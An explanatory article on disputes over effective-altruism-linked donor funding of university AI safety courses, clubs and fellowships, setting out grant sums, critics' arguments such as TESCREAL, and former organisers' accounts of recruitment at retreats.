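# Disputes over donor funding and ideology in university AI safety teaching

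## Who pays for AI safety teaching, and what they pay for

AI safety is research and teaching on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Students learn about it in ordinary university courses, student-taught seminars, and campus clubs that read papers together. Philanthropists have paid for much of this activity, and the largest donors have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with the resources available. Critics say the money spreads a worldview among students. Funders and instructors reply that it supports a neglected subject without restricting teachers.

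AI safety broadly includes preventing errors such as a self-driving car misreading a road sign, but in the disputes over donor money the term usually means work on catastrophic risks. The main concern is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Much of the technical work is called alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that deals with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation.

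Longtermism is the philosophical view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermists therefore have a strong reason to make preventing extinction a high priority. But a person can worry about AI catastrophe without being a longtermist, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive.

Academic freedom is the freedom of teachers and researchers to decide by scholarly standards, without outside direction, what to teach and publish. A gift agreement is the contract that states what a donor gives a university and on what conditions.

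"EA-linked" describes a donor whose money, staff or priorities have close ties to effective altruism. Some funders and grantees reject the label. Others share the concern about AI but keep their distance from the movement. Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who teaches about AI risk with a donor's support, told the Washington Post in 2023 that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News).

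### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-linked funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore found and investigated the grants, which is why its grant pages use the word "recommending" and why the same grant can appear on both organisations' websites.

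AI is one of many causes this donor funds. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given over $4 billion with Moskovitz and Tuna, to causes including malaria vaccines, lead poisoning and farm animal welfare, and had begun work on AI safety in 2015. It also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, so the money no longer comes only from one couple. In a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with the movement would change, and said it would keep funding the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement.

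Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of evaluators estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators to set how far to defer to each one, and software combines the two sets of estimates. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round had twelve evaluators and ended in recommendations of $34.33 million. Three of the recommended grants were for universities: $311,000 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, $170,000 for a "responsible AI" laboratory at Cornell and $101,000 for a language-processing group at Toronto. Together they make up less than 2% of the round, and all three are general support for research groups, not funding for courses. The Cornell money came entirely from evaluators on a separate "fairness" track,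 which counts against the idea that EA-linked donors fund only work on extinction.

The FTX Future Fund was a short-lived philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Its whole team resigned in November 2022 as the exchange collapsed. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". Its largest gifts to the effective altruism movement went to organisations outside the universities. Fortune (2022) listed $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, whose advisers included the fund's chief executive. The fund matters to the dispute over teaching mostly because it financed such organisations and because its collapse damaged the reputations of those associated with it.

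### Grants for courses

The most direct way to pay for teaching is a course development grant, which funds an academic to design and teach a particular course. Open Philanthropy ran an open call for these grants but has since closed it "for the foreseeable future". A mid-career academic could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000. The money could cover a summer salary, a graduate assistant, up to $10,000 for guest speakers, or a "teaching buyout", which releases a teacher from another class to make time for the new one. Recipients had some reporting duties.

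The individual grants are small by the standards of university fundraising. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $27,555 for an undergraduate seminar by Adam Elga and Calvin Baker on longtermism, existential risk and the future of humanity. It gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for Ben Levinstein's "Computation and Humanity's Future", which it described as covering alignment along with other topics in computer science and philosophy. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* records a grant of $31,773 in August 2023 for Daniel Brown's course on alignment. Open Philanthropy also made a July 2022 grant of $15,524 for Jared Moore's course on the philosophy of AI at the University of Washington. The four grants total $132,993.

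The call listed 17 past grantees or teams. Going by titles and descriptions, about five of the entries are mainly about AI: the courses at Utah, Illinois and Washington, one on mechanistic interpretability (how neural networks work internally) and one on law, ethics and alignment. Eight are about longtermism or effective altruism, including an economics course on analysing EA causes and an open online course on the movement. The rest, such as "Practical Ethics" and a course on forecasting, are harder to classify. Critics and defenders both discuss the programme as funding for AI safety teaching, but by this count it paid for more courses on the donor's general outlook than on AI. This makes it easier to understand why critics accuse it of spreading a worldview, although a course on longtermism may well argue against longtermism, and the call invited proposals on the arguments against it as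 well as for it.

If all 17 had cost $50,000, the top of the usual range, the total would have been $850,000. This is a rough guide, since some will have cost more and others much less, but it suggests that the whole programme cost less than a single grant to Stanford.

### Campus initiatives, clubs and summer fellowships

That January 2021 grant gave the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative $1.5 million over two years. Luby and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, taught a course there called "Preventing Human Extinction", and they planned to spend the money on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and "faculty support", according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Open Philanthropy had already given $250,000 in December 2019 and later added $630,000 for general support, bringing the total for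 the three grants to $2.38 million.

In its call for course proposals, Open Philanthropy listed "Preventing Human Extinction" among courses that it had not funded but would have been excited to fund. The money it gave therefore went to what developed around an existing course. Whether that counts as paying for the course depends partly on definition, and "faculty support" is vague enough to allow either reading.

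Student groups have drawn more attention than any other channel. The Washington Post story reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in the year and a half before the summer of 2023. It also reported that Open Philanthropy was paying many of the groups' leaders through a fellowship, some of them generously, and that a group could receive up to $100,000 a year for its expenses.

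Most clubs run on far less. Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, replied to the Post's article on 6 July 2023 in a forum thread, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He offered as typical one American organiser's budget of about $7,500 a year, excluding any pay for organisers: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. At that rate, $1 million would fund more than 130 groups for a year.

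Since July 2025 most university AI safety groups have received this money through Kairos, a non-profit that recruits and trains people for the field. Open Philanthropy closed its own programme for university groups and handed these groups over to Kairos, saying that organisers benefit from more active support than a large funder can give. Kairos gives each group an initial $500, followed by a budget that the organisers draft with a mentor. It accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy and sends effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two kinds of group are now formally separate, but Coefficient Giving funds both Kairos and the Centre.

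Summer fellowships pay students to work on a research project, often under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Chicago $301,800 in 2024 for its Existential Risk Laboratory, a fellowship for undergraduates and graduate students. In 2025 it gave $380,800, of which $244,728 went to the university and the rest to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that handles money for academic projects, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. The same non-profit received $400,000 from Open Philanthropy in June 2022 for a summer fellowship that it ran with the Stanford initiative. In Cambridge, England, Open Philanthropy gave £809,000 to an independent body, the Existential Risks Alliance, for a summer programme on AI risk. A programme can therefore carry a university's name, or benefit from a university town's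 reputation, while some or all of its money goes to an outside organisation.

### Posts

Donors also pay for people, mostly for research in the documented cases, which affects teaching indirectly because funded researchers may later teach or supervise students who do. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was offering postdoctoral researchers a stipend of $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus up to $10,000 for expenses. Its first fellow, Nisan Stiennon, took up the post at the University of California, Berkeley. At the University of Cambridge, David Krueger received $200,000 for computing resources to start a research group on deep learning and alignment. The ARM Fund lists the grant in its records, and its team recommended it under the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker in the effective altruism movement.

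Donor funding also includes ordinary research grants. In December 2025 Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University won $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving to make AI systems safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). Computer scientists rely on grants of this kind from many sources. Critics of donor-funded teaching seldom have these grants in mind, but the totals they quote include them.

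The teaching buyout may be the closest thing to a donor-funded teaching post. It is temporary and goes to someone the university has already hired. A donor who pays $30,000 for a buyout gets one new course, whereas one who endows a chair helps decide that a post in some subject will exist for decades.

### Courses, student-taught seminars and reading groups

All this money reaches students in different settings, which critics often treat as the same. Stanford had three of them by 2023. The first was the credit course taught by faculty. Luby and Edwards taught one, and the computer science department was soon to offer another on alignment, led by a postdoctoral fellow, which Edwards told the Post would be "a regular Stanford class". The second was the credit course taught by students. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, a student who had helped to found Stanford AI Alignment, emailed the university's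 student lists to advertise a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted towards a degree. The third was the reading group without credit. Stanford AI Alignment belonged to a wider scene of such groups, where members might get a free copy of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and could follow "AI Safety Fundamentals", a ready-made curriculum written by an OpenAI employee.

The differences between professor-taught courses, student-taught courses and reading groups matter to nearly every later argument. A professor who teaches a credit course has academic freedom to choose the readings and is accountable to a department for them. Students who teach for credit usually need a faculty member to sponsor the course, but they have no scholarly record of their own, and sponsors vary in how closely they review the course. A reading group does not need anyone at the university to approve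 its readings.

The money also goes to different recipients. Open Philanthropy made its course grants to universities, which could sign or refuse an agreement. A club without legal status that joins the Kairos programme gets a payment card with a spending limit, while the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative holds the funds. In that case, the university may have no gift to accept or decline.

Evidence about one setting therefore transfers poorly to another. Free books and bubble tea at a club's introductory evening don't show that a donor shaped Elga and Baker's syllabus at Princeton. A professor's experience of taking a grant and teaching as planned also doesn't rule out donor influence on a club whose reading list came from outside the university. The settings are easy to confuse at Stanford because the initiative that Luby and Edwards ran with Open Philanthropy's money also sponsored a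 student group.

### How much money

The best-known figure in the dispute comes from the July 2023 Washington Post story, which reported that Open Philanthropy alone had spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on recruiting able people to counter the dangers of rogue AI. The article's examples included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, research funding and scholarships, but because the article was about college students, a reader could easily conclude that students had received most of the money.

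Gertler disputed that impression in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. Gertler wrote that the figure was accurate for everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI over eight years, if that included part of its spending on effective altruism and existential risk, but that under 5% had gone to "student-oriented activities like groups and courses".

The two claims are compatible. Five per cent of half a billion is $25 million, or about $3 million a year, so the larger sum is not the price of campus teaching. The smaller sum is also uncertain, because Gertler did not list what counted as student-oriented, and the share would rise or fall depending on how summer fellowships, scholarships and the Stanford initiative were classified. Even a small share of a donor's budget can still matter on a campus, since a few million dollars a year pays for a lot of food, books and organisers'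 time, and the subject had few other funders when the spending began.

The sums have grown several times over since then. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (paying for courses, groups, fellowships and careers so that more people work on a subject). The total was $351 million in 2025, about ten times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round of that year. It was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). More may follow from other donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic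 and OpenAI go public as planned.

It is harder to tell how much of the recent money reaches students, because Coefficient Giving does not report student programmes separately from the total. The largest grants it names went to research organisations outside the universities, including $160 million for a new alignment group called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Total funding could therefore grow on that scale with almost no extra money for teaching.

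Kairos (2026), which supports university groups, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. That is $25 million a year, as much as Gertler's 5% would allow for the previous eight years combined. The comparison overstates the change because the Kairos money also covers a research training programme that expects to take well over 500 people in a round, workshops for people changing careers, and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos does not state how much is for university groups, but its programme for them had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and it planned to start new groups at leading universities.

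The course development programme is not accepting applications. Coefficient Giving may fund courses in other ways, as Open Philanthropy did when it gave $165,000 for Philip Trammell's intensive summer course at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. But the visible growth is in clubs, workshops and mentoring, where universities have the least say over what students read.

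## The view that donors have narrowed what students learn about AI

AI ethics researchers have been among the most persistent critics of this funding. They argue that students who come to AI through a donor-funded club or course learn to treat extinction as the main danger and discrimination or surveillance as a side issue.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru brought this view to a wide audience in a 2022 essay for Wired. She argued that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous form of AI safety, and that its donors had drawn the field's attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Gebru had lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models, and she now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

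The case about students has to be put together from several critics. It runs roughly like this:

1. A few wealthy donors decide that catastrophe is the AI problem that matters most.
2. They pay for the books, curricula, fellowships and posts through which students come across the subject.
3. Students therefore hear about extinction before they hear about discrimination or surveillance.
4. The material comes from a university or from technically accomplished people, so students take this ranking of dangers for neutral expertise.

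The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Donors' grant pages document which problem they chose and much of their spending, but critics mostly infer what students hear first and how they interpret it.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast, Hendrix (2024) interviewed four of the critics. One of them, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, described a recruitment effort with "money to create a funnel" that draws scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. As an example, Metcalf cited non-profits linked to effective altruism, which were reportedly spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much this crowded out other views. That argument would hold even if no donor ever told a teacher what to say. Metcalf also thought that most work in AI was practical and well grounded, and that it lacked only the money, attention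 and coherence of the other side.

Critics expect the imbalance to grow. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the effective altruism movement, is now one of its harshest opponents. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warned that the AI company's stock-market flotation would send the movement billions of dollars.

### A study of the AI safety community

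The most detailed research on the critics' side is "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Shazeda Ahmed, now at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, who worked with her at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Ahmed told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed a tight-knit group at AI events whose ideas were not yet mainstream. She began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's new fund was about to give that group far more money.

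The authors describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and they ask how it grows and sustains itself. The study is qualitative. They trace the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and then interpret what the community does at four "sites":

- web forums and career advice, where members debate, post research and steer newcomers towards jobs
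- forecasting, which produces estimates of how AI will develop
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on a question that the organisers have set

They conclude that these activities reinforce one another. For instance, a forecast that dangerous AI is close gives forum readers a reason to take the career advice. The community's members then carry its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

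The study opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who is curious about the ethics of AI and joins a student organisation. There the student reads *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of very capable AI, and finds forums about the future of humanity. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and only later notices how far one community has shaped these decisions. The narrowing that critics have in mind is this shift from a general interest in ethics to a career devoted to one class of risk.

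The student is invented, though the story is presented as approximating a "very real personal and professional path". Organisers of student groups offer some evidence that partly supports this. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, an appeal for new founders, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. But a survey of people who entered the field can't show how many students went to the same meetings and then did something else.

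None of the four sites is a classroom, so the study offers no evidence on what professors assigned, what they said about it, or what students believed before and after a course. By design, the study also does not examine other communities in depth. AI ethics has its own conferences, funders and favourite books, and without a comparison it is hard to know which of the practices described are peculiar to AI safety and which are common to any young academic field. The study is better evidence about clubs, which draw on the same forums and career advice, than about credit courses.

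The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's work. The editors chose this arrangement because they believed that computing venues were rejecting papers for being critical of the field. Some earlier reviewers had complained that papers generalised too much about people. Because fellow critics reviewed this paper, it is less likely that anyone challenged it on that point.

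### What students hear about first

Ahmed has since put the complaint in terms of money, saying in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief in an all-purpose AI that will solve social problems attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms AI is already known to cause. She may well be right, but she gave no figures, and a funding gap between research fields doesn't determine which ideas students encounter first. She also described her own undergraduate course at UCLA on critical AI studies, which covers how people around the world respond to AI. A student there could easily learn about labour and the environment first.

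The claim is most convincing for reading groups, where a ready-made curriculum on catastrophic risk largely determines what students cover first. Showing that donors have narrowed a whole degree would require comparing syllabuses, which these critics don't do.

Critics have a stronger case about the meaning of the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of the field, covering accidents, misuse and other harms, with a "Catastrophic Conception" focused mainly on disasters from future systems. It finds the catastrophic version widespread, even in sources that start from the broad one, and quotes Ahmed and her colleagues in support. A student who signs up for "AI safety" expecting the broad subject may be taught the narrow one without being told that the term has both meanings.

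The largest set of figures comes from *Whose Safety?*, a paper that Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society and published in November. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Of the safety abstracts, 11% mentioned a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

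Silva builds on Ahmed's study and on the work of Gebru and Torres, and concludes that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed and has little to do with how severe the harm is. Silva takes the philosophical basis for this claim from Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and well-off man, as if he stood for all human beings. On this view, a field can sincerely promise to protect humanity while overlooking most people.

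Some of the gap comes from how the authors defined the categories. They limited safety to work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and put most research on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a more convincing check that doesn't depend on the categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. The 11% figure has a different problem, because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people. A paper written to help prevent human extinction could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm.

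The figures also give little support to the idea that safety has pushed ethics out. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the period, and on the paper's own counts their share of the total rose slightly, from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety grew much faster, but in these conferences taken together it did not grow at the expense of ethics. (Other researchers have mapped how rarely the two fields write together, which is a separate matter from how much each publishes.)

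Another result is a problem for both camps. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. A student who learned AI safety from conference papers would read a great deal about the inner workings and failures of language models, and might go weeks without reading about extinction. If students do hear about extinction first, it is probably from introductory books and club curricula rather than from this research.

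Silva's study supports the claim that safety research pays little attention to race, but it does not show whether donors caused this. Silva did not record who funded the papers, and attributes the current definition of safety to AI companies and government institutes as well as non-profits. The study does not cover teaching.

### Taking a ranking for expertise

Even if students hear about extinction first, they would still have to mistake a contested ranking for settled knowledge, and critics' evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. She said they thought of it as just another grant and didn't ask what ideological project lay behind it, but she gave no names or numbers. The arrangement she described took professors out of teaching, whereas the buyouts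 in Open Philanthropy's course programme freed a teacher to prepare a new class. Her example shows how a professor might fail to notice a funder's outlook, but not that the outlook reached a lecture.

She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts in which people advised one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) similarly warned that the movement puts great emphasis on public relations and "brand-management", so the public should be wary of how its leaders present their views. Students who don't know that a funder has a particular outlook can't make allowances for it.

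Ahmed's other example is about prestige. She told UCLA DataX that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that a non-expert reader could take their views for the consensus. The same could happen to a first-year student, with or without donor funding. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told Rolling Stone that machines overtaking human intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva quotes the remark as an example of this ranking of risks. Students would hear Hinton's view whether or not anyone had paid for their reading group.

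A closed community may also mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks by building their own intellectual world outside universities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some substance. The sample is very small and only one person read the papers, but the pattern is a reason to teach such work as research in progress. Navaie proposes stricter standards within the field, which suggests that a person can share the critics' worry about rigour and still think the subject well worth teaching.

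People may also join without accepting the ranking. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Critics could read this as a first stage of recruitment, but it could equally mean that some students come for the company and keep their own opinions. Whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms is a separate question, which experiments could test.

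### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres go beyond criticizing what donors leave out and argue that the outlook behind the funding is itself harmful. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.

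The paper mainly criticizes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. DAIR, Gebru's institute, presents the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, which sought to breed supposedly better people. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among those building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks and follow safety procedures suited to them.

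The dispute extends to university courses because of the term "existential risk". According to *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026), Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term four years later for threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman. Torres told Hendrix that writers in this tradition also count our descendants as "humanity", whatever form they take. Under that definition, our own species could disappear without "human extinction" having occurred, provided that suitable successors replaced it. Students would be unlikely to guess this from the title of a class on preventing extinction.

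Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* makes the boldest version of the claim. It calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and says its emphasis on safety is part of the strategy. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* uses Ahmed's study to make a milder version, tracing the culture of AI safety back to transhumanism and cybernetics, the mid-century science of control systems.

The obvious objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while campaigning for eugenics, but a lecturer who teaches correlation today is not teaching eugenics. Similarly, whether an AI system could escape human control depends on facts about AI systems. An idea's origins also don't show what is on a syllabus. A professor might assign Bostrom alongside Gebru, or assign Bostrom to rebut his argument.

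Brennan adds in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label combines separate beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and the label groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to speed up. Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that both men share, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who don't think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry more about something else, such as climate change.

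That argument is right about a large and near risk, since people can want to avoid dying without caring about posthuman descendants. It is less convincing when the risk is smaller or more remote. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction this century is one in a thousand and still disagree about whether a university should devote its next lectureship to that risk or to software that wrongly denies people housing. Their disagreement would be about how to weigh an unlikely disaster for everyone against a present injury to some. Brennan also spends much of the essay attacking Torres's hostility to technological progress, which has no bearing on whether the label is accurate.

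Critics have two replies to the point about ancestry. Torres concedes to Hendrix that many people at AI companies, including friends at Google DeepMind, reject the TESCREAL vision or have never heard of it. But Torres's claim is about the ideas that set the direction of the movement and its institutions, so employees who don't hold those ideas don't refute it. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the culture of AI safety fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the claims. This is a fair reason to tell students where the ideas came from, but not a reason to think the ideas are false. Students could also examine the history and culture of AI ethics.

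The first reply works only if the older ideas still appear in what students read, which will vary from course to course. Transhumanist assumptions can enter wherever "existential risk" covers damage to humanity's future as well as extinction, because that definition requires a view of what a good future would have been. A course on longtermism has to address that question, and much of the critics' argument would apply to one that assigned only longtermists. An alignment course that teaches students to test whether a language model deceives its users doesn't need to draw on any of the seven movements in the acronym.

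## The view that recruitment is presented as education

Some of the sharpest critics of the clubs are former organisers and participants. Several of them accept that AI may be dangerous, and a few still work on the problem. They object to how students come to share that belief. A club's introductory "fellowship" looks like a class, with weekly readings and a discussion leader, but these critics found that organisers measured success by how many people joined.

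Their accounts contain three charges: that clubs put social and financial pressure on students, that students adopt the movement's ranking of the world's problems without working through it, and that organisers conceal their aims. A club could do any one of these things without doing the others.

### Retreats, free travel and paid organisers

The best-known account is *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, posted on the effective altruism movement's forum in 2023. Its author, Dave, had just resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism club. He had joined its introductory programme in the spring of his first year. Three months later, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then for a retreat. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference.

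At the retreat, people kept discussing ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded along. Almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first, and found that people at the movement's events rewarded him socially for it. After several months and some reading of the movement's critics, he decided, "I got duped."

Dave argues that retreats disable a person's "epistemic immune system", the habits people normally use to test claims. A newcomer among strangers is reluctant to contradict the organisers. For days, people talk confidently about subjects the newcomer knows nothing about, and the timetable leaves no time to look up counterarguments. The newcomer ends up trusting the others, and any later reading has to overcome an opinion that has already formed. Dave acknowledges that the opinion may be correct.

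Organisers who favour retreats describe much the same process. *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 Harvard Crimson article by Scott and Wall-Feng, quotes advice that Trevor Levin, a co-president of the university-wide group, had posted online. Levin recommended plenty of one-to-one time, a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing" and a mixture of new recruits and "moderately charismatic" people who were already committed. He wrote that most of the important thinking at a retreat is "social/emotional", and that retreats could speed up commitment by as much as 100 times. He denied that this tricked anyone, saying that a retreat gives people time to move towards values they already wanted to live by.

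So Levin and Dave disagree less about what happens at a retreat than about whether it is a fair way to change someone's mind. Dave's experience as a host also suggests that retreats are less persuasive than either of them implies. He ran one for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and by his own account convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously. He felt that he had failed, which shows that he had been trying to convince them.

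Some of the most generous offers went to people who had not yet started university. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature by student journalists at Penn, describes the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in Berkeley funded by Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. In 2022 the fellowship chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Evan Osgood left the programme convinced that alignment was a serious problem, and is now a student at Penn who researches attacks against language models.

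Another participant, whom the magazine calls Alice because she fears retaliation, had a much worse time. On the last night, an instructor took her away from a party to argue that biology might help to explain why men did better in the movement. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off. She argued back as coolly as she could, because showing emotion would have counted against her, but she was crying by the time it went off. This is one person's account, and the argument was about sex differences, not AI. It still illustrates how a rule that every idea deserves calm debate can put pressure on the person with the most at stake.

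Pay has caused more outrage than travel. The Washington Post's 2023 article, as reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, described an Open Philanthropy fellowship that gave undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that this figure was prorated. He wrote that a student who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city might receive it, but that most organisers got much less.

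Other figures support him. According to Scott and Wall-Feng, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for 116 organisers in the autumn of 2022, an average of under $27,000 each, though the grants may have covered different lengths of time. A commenter on Dave's post quoted the fellowship's published scale of $45,000 to $80,000 for a full-time undergraduate in the United States, and noted that most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours a week for most of the year, that is roughly $17,000 to $30,000.

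Prorating lowers the yearly sum, however, without changing the hourly rate. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the scale works out at between $22.50 and $40 an hour. Another commenter remembered campus jobs at Haverford College, near Philadelphia, paying $9 or $10. Gertler therefore corrected the impression that students were drawing professional salaries for running a club in their spare time, but he did not answer Dave's objection, which is that other students run their clubs for nothing. (Dave called his own pay "outrageous" and did not give the amount.)

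It is harder to say whether the money changed anyone's behaviour. Dave did not think it had made him take the job more seriously. One commenter argued that high pay attracts people who want the money, and that a student club has no good way to assess or remove them. Another suggested that an organiser who believes funders prefer AI safety may start promoting it, and then come to believe in it sincerely to avoid the discomfort of promoting something they doubt. Both effects are plausible, but neither commenter had evidence that they had occurred.

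A second former organiser, who had helped restart a club at another university, came closest to giving an example. The organiser was "quite certain" of being able to get money from the Centre for Effective Altruism by pretending to put AI safety first, but wasn't willing to lie. This shows what one organiser thought the Centre wanted, not how it chose whom to fund. Zazie Huml's experience at Harvard points the other way. Huml told Scott and Wall-Feng that the undergraduate group was at first "only focused on longtermism and AI", and Huml nearly gave up on it. But someone in the group said resources were available to anyone who took the initiative, and Huml went on to lead several global health projects there, including a study of lead exposure in poorer countries.

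Fairness is another argument for paying organisers. Xander Davies, a co-founder of Harvard's AI safety team, regarded his grant as "an hourly wage" because he had left other jobs to do the work. A club that relies on volunteers tends to be led by people who can afford to work unpaid. Dave accepted this point and proposed paying according to need or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour.

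### Deference to the movement's ranking of causes

Effective altruists use the term "cause prioritisation" for comparing the world's problems and deciding which deserves the most effort. In principle, each member does this personally. Dave reported that every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology. He suspected that most had deferred to organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, instead of making the comparison themselves, and that they would have been embarrassed to admit it.

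Students defer to others in every lecture, which is not a fault in itself, since nobody can check the whole of chemistry in a semester. But the clubs promise to teach people how to find the answer. If they then reward those who arrive at one particular answer, they give their members a false idea of how they got there.

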